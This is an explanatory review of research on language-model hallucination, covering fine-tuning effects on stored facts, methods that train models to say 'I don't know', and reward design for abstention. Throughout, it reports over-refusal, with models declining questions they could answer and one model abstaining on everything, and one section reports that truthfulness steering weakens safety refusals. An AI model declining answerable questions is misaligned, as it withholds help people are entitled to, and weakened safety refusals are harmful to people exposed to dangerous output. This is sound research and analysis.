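A model that can't connect a question to its answer can still learn what the answers tend to look like. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) define a "blind guess" as the set of probabilities that gives the lowest average loss over the unfamiliar training examples when the model ignores the question. They predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this guess when given an unfamiliar question.

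To test the idea, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, where each question has four options. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. For the unfamiliar questions in this second set, giving B and C equal probability has a log-loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for giving all four letters equal probability.

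On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread across the letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C, whatever the correct answer was. The two training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have determined how the models guessed. This suggests replacing the answers in unfamiliar training examples with "I don't know" as a remedy.

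However, the experiment is about questions that the model couldn't have answered, so it doesn't explain why PaLM 2-S got worse at questions it had previously answered reliably.

### Losing old facts while learning new ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this loss by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. They then tested it on highly known facts held out of the training set.

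In the first one or two passes over the training data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, this accuracy fell to 78% and then levelled off. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed high throughout and ended at about 96%.

Two models with seven and eight billion parameters lost less accuracy, ending at about 85% with the unknown facts and 95–97% without them. In all three models, accuracy fell more on facts the model had known less reliably. In the small model, for example, accuracy on maybe-known facts fell from about 64% to 43%. But leaving out the unknown facts reduced accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16% to 5%, while the mixture with unknown facts left it at 14%.

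A developer who wants the model to learn a format but no new facts can update only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to storing facts, stay frozen. This kept accuracy on held-out facts at 93%, and the model learned only 1% of the new facts. It is unclear how well this works in larger models. In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues write that updating all the attention weights was not enough to protect known facts, which contradicts their results for the small model.

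Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts while keeping the old ones. Researchers first trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a frozen copy. They then continued training on all the facts, with an added penalty equal to the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and the model's. The model could still learn the new answers, but the penalty discouraged other changes to its predictions.

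They compared this with methods that restrict the parameters instead. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, and a snapshot penalty pulls them towards their earlier values. Elastic weight consolidation works like a snapshot penalty but applies a stronger penalty to the parameters that matter most for known facts.

| Method | Held-out known facts correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
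| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Snapshot penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

The researchers also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on 229 known facts rose from about 82% to a peak of 86.9%, then ended at 79.5%, a net loss of only about six facts. With self-distillation, accuracy ended at 85.2%, and the quality of the model's responses was about the same with both methods. The harm from ordinary fine-tuning may be fairly small with typical instruction data and a sensible stopping point.

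### Which new facts do the most damage

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people to control exactly what a model had seen. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people. They used half of the 2,000 as known examples in fine-tuning and the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people were unknown to the model until fine-tuning.

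In one experiment, the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as majors, were all about unknown people, while the questions about the other three attributes were all about known people. Accuracy on the first attribute fell by more than half for the test people, even though the model had seen their biographies.

The researchers then varied the number of unknown people. When the training set also included known people's majors, accuracy declined slowly until the unknown people dominated. Without the known people's majors, even a few unknown people reduced accuracy severely. At a 5% share, both versions include the majors of about 50 unknown people, but one also includes the majors of about 950 known people. The overall share of new facts therefore mattered less than whether all the examples of one kind were new. Part of the difference may arise because the models trained without known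 people's majors were trained on far fewer questions about majors.

To see what changed inside the model, the researchers measured its attention to the person's name, which is the weight it gave the name as it began to answer. Fine-tuning on unknown facts reduced this weight, and larger reductions were associated with more errors. A model that gives less weight to the name and more to the rest of the question will tend to produce the right kind of answer for the question but the wrong one for that person.

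However, this link may not be causal. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the attention layers' output close to its original values, the model made fewer errors on real questions from Wikidata, but its attention to the names in those questions fell even further.

Ending the training with known facts repaired most of the damage. The first 80% of the training examples were unknown facts and the last 20% were known ones. The resulting model performed almost as well as one trained only on known facts, while training on the same examples in random order gave clearly worse results. The final examples were about different people from the test questions, so the model could not have relearned the test facts from them. It must have kept those facts in its parameters and lost only the ability to produce them reliably.

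### Telling the mechanisms apart

A model may lose facts it knew for at least three reasons. It may have learned to guess, as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. The new facts may interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way. Or training may have made the new answers more probable in all contexts. Dang and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues that found such increases even in unrelated contexts.

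Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by teaching the small Qwen model which countries invented places were in. Some of the places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", which combines parts of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases, but a million realistic names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with only about 4 for a million identifiers.

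The researchers also made the names less realistic by replacing one or two of their tokens with random ones. With 10,000 places, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for the realistic names, 7.2 points with one token replaced, 3.8 points with two replaced, and 2.1 points for the identifiers. Even before fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of the more realistic names were closer to those of real cities.

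Another version of the experiment replaced the countries with invented labels. Accuracy still fell by only 4 points when the places had random identifiers. With realistic place names, it fell by 38 to 41 points whether the countries were real or invented. A general rise in the probability of new answers therefore can't explain most of the loss, because it would have led the model to place real cities in the invented countries even when the new places had random identifiers.

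Interference explains these results better. Suppose the network stores each fact as a link between its representation of a place and a country. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then raises the score of "Greece" for other places too, in proportion to how similar their representations are to Bergadena's. Milan's representation is quite similar, so after enough such changes another country may overtake Italy. In the mathematical version of this account, the risk to an old fact grows with

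number of new facts × average squared similarity

and falls with the lead that the correct answer had at the start. This also fits the finding that less reliably known facts suffer more.

The formula correctly predicts the order of the results but not their size. The average similarity to real cities was 0.71 for realistic names and 0.45 for identifiers, so by the formula a million identifiers should cause far more forgetting than 10,000 realistic names. In the experiments, they caused less. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative and use it only to predict which facts cause more forgetting.

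Guessing is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers argue that it can't account for the difference between the two kinds of name, because both give the model the same practice at answering questions it doesn't know. But a model could learn to guess only about things that look like "Loc_fcfb46ee" and still answer normally about real cities.

Self-distillation provides stronger evidence against guessing as the main cause. The model still learned 93% of the unknown answers, so it had plenty of practice at answering unfamiliar questions, but it lost few of the old facts. The method worked about as well when the penalty covered only the 76 tokens to which the frozen copy assigned the highest probability at each position, but it didn't help at all with 76 random tokens. Protecting the old facts seems to require preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers, as one would expect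 if the new facts interfere with that ranking.

Dang and colleagues found that similar wording also makes errors spread between tasks. They trained models on a reasoning task with unknown facts, then tested them on variants of the task. Accuracy fell by 17–19% on variants with similar wording and by only 6–7% on those with different wording. Whether the variant had the same meaning made little difference.

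This kind of interference can happen even when a model has spare capacity. Storing which of about 200 countries each of a million places is in takes roughly 8 million bits, far less than the 3 billion or so that this model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. A model that is already full may also lose old facts for lack of space, as in the experiments by Pan and colleagues.

### Why Guo and Li recommend fine-tuning on arbitrary facts

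Guo and Li argue that additional fine-tuning on arbitrary facts should reduce hallucination, because it leads the model to allot more memory to them. Their argument concerns different facts from the studies above, so it does not necessarily contradict them. Guo and Li's fine-tuning experiments used labelled false claims and measured only how well the model recognised the serial numbers and ISBNs it had trained on. They did not test whether the model retained other facts, such as the capitals of countries. Gekhman and colleagues trained on questions with correct answers, without any labelled false claims, and tested facts outside the training set.

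Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learned new facts and became less accurate on old ones in the same run. With ordinary fine-tuning, it learned 94.6% of the 8,000 new facts, or about 7,600, while its accuracy on old facts fell by 15 percentage points from its peak. If the model knew more than about 50,000 old facts as vulnerable as the ones tested, it lost more facts than it gained. With self-distillation, that threshold would be about 340,000.

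Guo and Li used LoRA, but fine-tuning may still have harmed their model's recall of old facts, because the correction that LoRA adds can affect every answer. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, accuracy on old facts ended about 10 points below its peak even with LoRA. Guo and Li's corrections were much smaller and changed only attention weights, so they may have done less harm.

The type of fact probably matters too. Fine-tuning a model on a company's product codes may do little harm to its existing knowledge, because the codes resemble the random identifiers that hardly affected knowledge of real places. Fine-tuning it on the birthdays of thousands of people with ordinary names could make its answers less reliable about people covered in its earlier training.

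## How models are taught to decline, and how they recognise what they know

Replacing the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know" gives a model practice at declining instead of guessing. Methods based on this idea can cut false answers sharply, but the models also decline questions they used to answer correctly.

### The basic recipe

Researchers first ask the model questions they have the answers to, and mark each response right or wrong. They then fine-tune the model to answer the questions it got right and decline the ones it got wrong. The marks reflect what that model knows, so each model needs its own training set.

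Later work built on two methods from 2024. In R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to the end of each training answer, depending on whether the model had answered the question correctly. Cohen and colleagues gave the model a new token that means "I don't know". Whenever the model failed to predict the next token of its training text, they moved part of the target probability from the correct token to the new one.

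In *ConfRAG*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply the recipe almost unchanged and call their method ConfQA. They generated questions about single attributes of entities in DBPedia, a public database of facts. Llama-3.1-70B answered them, and a larger model marked the answers. The training target was the correct answer if Llama had been right and "I am unsure about the answer" if it had been wrong. Every prompt included an instruction to answer only if confident.

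One pass through 3,000 of these examples also changed the model's behaviour on other tests. Each table cell gives the figure before and after training. The last column is the error penalty L above which the trained model scores higher than the original.

| Test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 52.0% → 31.5% | 26.0% → 5.2% | 22.0% → 63.3% | 0.99 |
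| IMDB (films) | 44.8% → 32.5% | 21.0% → 4.2% | 34.2% → 63.3% | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 20.0% → 4.9% | 35.9% → 2.1% | 44.1% → 93.1% | 0.45 |
| CRAG (mixed questions) | 58.7% → 39.4% | 25.7% → 4.4% | 15.6% → 56.2% | 0.91 |

The reported fall in hallucination from 20–40% to below 5% is accurate except on DBPedia, where the rate was 5.2%. But the model almost stopped answering on SimpleQA, and on DBPedia it gave up about one correct answer for every error it avoided, so the training is worthwhile there only if a wrong answer is at least as bad as a right answer is good.

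Much of this caution depends on the instruction to answer only if confident. Before training, the instruction was nearly useless. On SimpleQA it reduced correct answers by 3.2 points and wrong answers by only 0.7 points. After training, the model was much more cautious with the instruction than without it. Without it, the trained model answered 17.3% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 26.8% wrongly. Compared with the original model, it lost fewer than 3 points of correct answers and avoided 9 points of errors, a much better trade-off than the one in the table.

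The switch also gives an estimate of true over-refusal. With the instruction, correct answers on SimpleQA fell from 17.3% to 4.9%, so on net about 12 of the 93 abstentions per hundred questions were over-refusals. That is a small share of the abstentions, but it equals more than two thirds of the correct answers the model gave without the instruction.

The choice of training questions also mattered. When the researchers used MMLU, the set of exam questions, instead of DBPedia, the model got 0.6% of SimpleQA questions right and abstained on 98.8%. They suspect that mixing facts with reasoning tasks lowers a model's confidence in general. When they kept the DBPedia questions but always trained on the correct answer, errors on SimpleQA rose to 68.4%, which is consistent with the earlier findings about unfamiliar answers.

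ConfQA is more useful when another source can answer the questions the model declines. Huang, Xu and colleagues built a system that uses the model's answer if it gives one and a search result if it doesn't. On SimpleQA this system got 77.2% right, compared with 78.1% for one that always searched. On CRAG it was slightly more accurate than always searching and cut the typical response time from 1.9 seconds to 1.3. If the model declines a question it could have answered, the search adds a fraction of a second, but the system can still return a correct answer.

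### Declining part of an answer

A biography or mathematical proof can be partly right, so a model that declines to write any of it also withholds the correct parts. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) therefore train models to decline individual fragments of a response.

For a biography, the pretrained model writes a draft, and a program splits it into claims. A larger model checks each claim against the person's Wikipedia article, and the training target keeps only the correct ones. In mathematics, each step depends on the previous ones, so the target keeps everything before the first mistake and replaces the rest with "Unsure from here". A model trained on these targets may solve half of a problem and stop.

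Developers can adjust how cautious the model becomes. For each prompt, the pretrained model writes several drafts, and a program ranks them by accuracy. Building the training targets from the less accurate drafts gives a low estimate of what the model can do, which leads to shorter and more reliable responses. Developers have to choose the level of caution before training, and changing it requires training another model.

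Franzmeyer and colleagues trained Llama3-70B on biographies, mathematics, medical questions and programming. At the most cautious setting, 87% of the fragments in its responses were correct on average, up from 51% with ordinary fine-tuning. However, its responses contained only 25% of the correct fragments needed for a full answer, about half of what ordinary fine-tuning achieved. For full answers that need 100 fragments, a rough calculation from these averages gives about 47 correct and 45 wrong fragments from the ordinary model, and about 25 correct and 4 wrong from the cautious one. The cautious model therefore scores higher if the penalty for a wrong fragment is more than about half the credit for a correct one.

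Whether people want such responses depends on the task. GPT-5 rated a less cautious version's biographies above the original model's in 66% of comparisons, but its responses in the other three subjects in only 42–45%. The researchers also tried keeping the doubtful fragments and labelling them as uncertain. The responses were then about as complete as with ordinary fine-tuning, and their unlabelled parts were about as accurate as in the standard method. In computer code, a doubtful line that the user can check is often more useful than no line.

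### One question, marked by degrees

The basic recipe puts every question into one of two groups, but a model recalls many facts only some of the time. *Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning*, the method in *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), replaces the two groups with a score.

Suppose the training set includes the question "When is Mia Holdner's birthday?" The researchers show the model three other questions with their answers, then ask this one. They do this five times, with different examples each time, and a second model checks each response against April 1. The knowledge score is the share of the five responses that are correct, and it determines how much the example counts in training:

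weight = (5 × score + 1)/6

If the model answers "April 1" three times out of five, the score is 0.6, and the model trains on "April 1" with a weight of 0.67. If it is right every time, the weight is 1. If it is never right, the weight is 1/6, and the target is "April 1" followed by a special token that means "I don't know".

After training, the model might respond to a question about another obscure person with "August 29" and then the special token. An application can show the guess with a warning or replace it with "I don't know". The researchers put the token last because the method worked better when the model wrote its answer before deciding whether to flag it. Having the answer probably helps the model judge it.

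The paper compares the method with R-Tuning on Llama 3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, using the same special token for both. It reports how often each method flagged right answers. The other two columns below are calculated from its figures for accuracy and the share of flags that fell on wrong answers. The score counts a flagged answer as an abstention and uses an error penalty of 1.

| Test | Method | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Score per 100 questions |
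|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% | 8 |
| | Knowledge-weighted | 11% | 56% | −4 |
| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% | −4 |
| | Knowledge-weighted | 22% | 51% | −26 |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% | 27 |
| | Knowledge-weighted | 4% | 22% | 31 |

The new method greatly reduces over-refusal, which the paper emphasises, but it also lets through many more errors. With a penalty of 1, it scores worse than R-Tuning on two of the three tests. It separates right from wrong answers somewhat better than R-Tuning, but most of the drop in over-refusal comes from flagging fewer answers, both right and wrong. This is as expected, because the examples that teach the model to flag have a sixth of the normal weight.

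### A token that absorbs doubt

In *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) present SEAL, a method that adds a rejection token to the vocabulary and determines during training how much probability the token should get. This avoids the marking step. SEAL adapts the approach of Cohen and colleagues to supervised fine-tuning.

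Take a training example that asks who first walked on the moon. The correct next token is "Neil", but the model gives it a probability of 0.1 and gives "Yuri" 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning would aim for a probability of 1 on "Neil". SEAL moves part of that target to the rejection token:

share moved = 0.5 × (1 − probability of the correct token / highest probability)

Here the rejection share is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.5) = 0.4, so the target is 60% "Neil" and 40% rejection. If "Neil" were already the model's first choice, the rejection share would be zero, and an extra penalty would discourage the model from putting any probability on rejection. At least half of the target always stays on the correct answer, so the model still learns some unfamiliar facts.

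The trained model can use the rejection token without ever declining to answer. In the main experiments, a search procedure tracked several possible responses and lowered the scores of those where the token had a high probability. For Llama-3-8B, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, from 67.0% to 64.1%, while SEAL reached 66.5%. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, SEAL raised accuracy from 33.2% to 39.0%. Used this way, the token improves recall, although part of the gain comes from the search itself.

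The trade-off returns when the model is free to output the rejection token. Asked who wrote the lyrics of "He Ain't Heavy, He's My Brother", the ordinarily fine-tuned model answered Bob Dylan. The SEAL model began the same sentence, produced the rejection token where the name should go, and started again with a refusal. Raising the cap on the moved share above 0.5 made the model decline more of the questions it didn't know, but also answer fewer of those it did. SEAL still did better than R-Tuning on both counts.

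### Why refusing spreads to answerable questions

All these methods use examples about particular questions to teach a model to decline, and the model then declines other questions too. *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains why these include some it could have answered.

Training on an example moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. This also lowers the loss on a second example if the direction that would lower its loss is similar, and leaves it about the same if the two directions are at right angles. Researchers can therefore estimate how training on one example affects the loss on another by taking the dot product of their gradients, the lists of numbers that describe these directions.

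Zhu and colleagues used this to estimate how much each "I don't know" example would encourage the model to refuse questions it couldn't answer, as intended, and how much it would encourage the model to refuse questions it could answer. Across examples from MMLU, the correlation between the two effects was 0.886. Examples that strongly encourage the intended refusals usually encourage the unwanted ones too, so a developer can't simply pick out the harmless examples.

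Training on correct answers may do little to offset this. The researchers also found that the average directions for refusing and for answering correctly were roughly at right angles, so each kind of training has little immediate effect on the other. These are estimates for a single small training step, and the effects may change as training continues.

Their own method, GRAIT, selects the refusal examples with the strongest effect on unanswerable questions, then gives more weight to those with the largest gap between the two effects. For the examples with real answers, it uses the questions the model got right most reliably. These are the results for Llama3-8B:

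| Method | MMLU correct | MMLU wrong | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.8% | 33.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| R-Tuning | 63.9% | 21.6% | 56.6% | 28.3% |
| GRAIT | 50.4% | 6.9% | 55.3% | 18.3% |

On TriviaQA, GRAIT is clearly better than R-Tuning, with 10 points fewer errors and almost as many correct answers. On MMLU, it mainly declines more often than R-Tuning, with 14.7 points fewer errors but also 13.5 points fewer correct answers.

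Zhu and colleagues rank the methods with a measure that amounts to the percentage of right answers minus a penalty times the percentage of wrong ones. The penalty is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers, which is about 2 on MMLU. There, GRAIT scores 36 and R-Tuning scores 20. With a penalty of 1, the scores would be 43.5 and 42.3, and with a penalty below about 0.9, R-Tuning would score higher.

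The weighting designed to prevent over-refusal contributed very little. Without it, correct answers on MMLU fell from 50.4% to 49.6%. The choice of answerable questions had a much larger effect. When the researchers picked them at random instead of by reliability, the model got 61.4% right and 20.5% wrong. They think questions the model only half knows resemble the ones it is learning to refuse, so the contradictory targets make the training less effective. The training set's ratio of four refusals to every answer probably matters too.

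Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it. Their experiments support the first claim better than the second, because a high correlation in two models doesn't rule out a better method. The correlation does suggest that the internal signals a model uses to decline are fairly general.

### Features for familiar names

A model needs some internal sign of what it knows to decline the right questions. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one in Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, using sparse autoencoders. These small networks break down a model's internal state into a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it.

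Researchers asked language models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active at the end of a name for one group but not for the other.

They found features of both kinds, mostly in the middle layers of the network, and the best ones worked for all four types of entity. One feature responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan", and to the non-existent film "20 Angry Men" but not to "12 Angry Men". The unknown-entity features were also more active for the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

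These features affect whether a model answers or refuses. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model, it refused almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so it could no longer use this feature, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-entity feature had a weaker effect on average, but in one case it made the model invent details about a player who didn't exist.

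The researchers had found the features with autoencoders trained on the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning for chat. Pretraining had apparently already produced a signal for familiar names, which fine-tuning then connected to refusal. This may be why methods like ConfQA need only a few thousand examples, since they only have to teach a model how to use the signal. The evidence is limited because the effects were smaller in larger models and the artificial changes were about twice the size of the model's normal internal state.

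### Refusal as the default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how similar features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default whenever a user asked a question. The model answered only when features that respond to familiar people and topics switched this group off.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model answered that it could find no record of such a person. The name didn't activate the familiarity features, so the model's default of declining to answer stayed on. For Michael Jordan, the familiarity features suppressed this default, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated those features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess.

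A familiar name can switch off the default of declining even when the model lacks the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. The familiarity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

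This mechanism would save a good deal of memory, because a model can record that a person is familiar without recording which facts it has about them. It would also make the model overconfident about obscure details of familiar subjects. Huang, Xu and colleagues noticed that many SimpleQA questions ask for such details about fairly popular subjects, for example the release date of the third service pack for a minor edition of Windows. The models they tested overstated their confidence more on SimpleQA than on the other tests, as one would expect if the models were judging whether they knew the subject rather than the detail.

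This account is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an effect. Models may also have more specific signals, since Ferrando and colleagues found features that seem to represent uncertainty and help predict whether an answer will be wrong.

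### Side effects on safety refusals

Chatbots also decline harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to make a weapon. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) that making a model more truthful can weaken these refusals.

Researchers fine-tuned a very small set of added parameters in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This gave them a direction in the model's internal state that made it less truthful, and they shifted its internal state in the opposite direction. The last two columns show how often the model complied with harmful prompts from two safety tests.

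| Push towards truth | TruthfulQA correct | AdvBench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Two existing methods for making models more truthful had the same side effect. The last row may overstate the specific conflict between truthfulness and safety, because a strong push can damage a model's behaviour generally. But a push of 3 already undid many of the refusals while raising accuracy by only 6 points.

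The researchers attribute the conflict to shared components. They switched off attention heads, the separate units within the attention layers, one at a time. Some heads made wrong answers more likely, some made refusals more likely, and some did both. When they disabled the 20 most important heads that did both, the model complied with many more harmful requests. This confirms that those heads support refusals, but not that weakening them caused the gain in truthfulness.

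Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. After training on harmless common-sense questions, the model complied with 9.2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, up from 0.8%. Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the features behind refusals, then removed the part of each training update that would have changed those features. With this protection, the model complied with 0.6% of the prompts and still learned the task.

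None of these experiments trained a model to say "I don't know". Steering a model towards truth made it more willing to answer. The methods in this section make a model less willing to answer, so they might leave safety refusals intact or even strengthen them. A developer who tries to correct over-refusal by making a model more willing to answer is closer to what Mahmoud and colleagues tested, and has more reason to check that the model still refuses harmful requests.

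## Rewards for correct, wrong and withheld answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts rather than from supervised examples of which questions to decline. The developer mainly has to choose the rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Rewards that seem sensible can still fail in training, and several teams have ended up with models that decline almost everything.

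### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p − L(1 − p), which exceeds the reward for abstaining only when p > L/(1 + L). C. K. Chow published this kind of rule in 1970, in work on automatic recognition. A developer who wants a threshold of t can set L to t/(1 − t), which is 9 for a threshold of 90%. A model that followed the rule perfectly would be right on more than a fraction t of the questions it answered, since each answer would have a probability above t of being right.

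The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error or an abstention. This makes both L and the threshold zero. Guessing earns p on average, which is never less than the 0 for abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 on average. Giving errors and abstentions −1 instead of 0 doesn't change the threshold, because guessing then earns 2p − 1 on average, which is never less than the −1 for abstaining.

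Developers can also reward abstention directly. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −L and an abstention scores *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct exceeds (L + *a*)/(1 + L). Giving 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for an error therefore sets the same 50% threshold as giving 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

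The rule describes what an ideal model would do. Training has to get there by trial and error, most often with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence between the current model and the original one, to limit how much the model changes.

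Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question, of which two are correct, four are wrong and two are abstentions.

| Response | Advantage with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | Advantage with 1 for correct, 0 otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.51 | +1.73 |
| Abstained | +0.30 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.58 |

The usual reward discourages abstentions exactly as much as errors. The three-way reward makes abstention more likely here because the wrong answers outnumber the correct ones. If four responses had been correct and two wrong, the advantage of abstaining would have been −0.30. GRPO in effect estimates p from the group's attempts and compares it with the threshold.

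The estimate fails when a group lacks one of the outcomes. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If six are wrong and two are abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each error has an advantage of −0.58. These values are the same whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty.

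### TruthRL

The best-known test of the three-way reward is by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, which first appeared in 2025. They trained two open-weight models on CRAG, a set of mixed factual questions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. They then tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Correct, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
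|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Training on correctness alone gave the most correct answers and practically eliminated abstention. TruthRL gave fewer correct answers, but its reduction in errors was much larger than that loss. It scores higher than the correctness reward when the error penalty is above about 0.13 without documents, or 0.27 with them. R-Tuning, the supervised method, did much worse than TruthRL on both counts.

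TruthRL also seems to have abstained on questions it would have got wrong. On a subset of CRAG that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time, while some of the other methods were wrong nearly every time. It kept answering in mathematics, a subject it hadn't trained on. It got 84.6% of the school problems in GSM8K right, while the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of them.

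Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, which moves the threshold. With documents, the results on CRAG were:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The first step up avoids 7.5 errors per hundred questions and loses about one correct answer. The second avoids 3.6 errors but loses 6.1 correct answers, which is a much worse trade-off unless errors are very harmful.

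### From no abstention to nothing else

Smaller models can react much more strongly to the same change. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, each with four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer −1. The table shows the percentages of correct, wrong and withheld answers after training.

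| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

As expected, neither model abstained at −0.5, because a random choice among four options meets the 25% threshold. At 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether. It had originally got 46.8% of the questions right, well below the 65% threshold, so always abstaining earned more than always answering. But it must have known some of the answers well, and an ideal model would have kept giving those answers.

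Qwen did better, with errors falling from 32.5% to 10.3%, but this comparison overstates the benefit of training because the 32.5% comes from a test without an "I don't know" option. With the option, the untrained model got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training therefore removed about 17 errors and 17 correct answers per hundred questions, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least as much harm as a correct answer does good. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

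Jha and colleagues had the opposite problem with open-ended mathematics, where Granite almost never said "I don't know" before reinforcement learning. There were hardly any abstentions to reward, and the model never abstained after training. They got it to abstain by first fine-tuning it on medical questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know".

### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced how a model comes to decline everything in *KARL*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on real search queries from NaturalQuestions (NQ), with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Like the group of six errors and two abstentions above, these groups push the model to abstain more.

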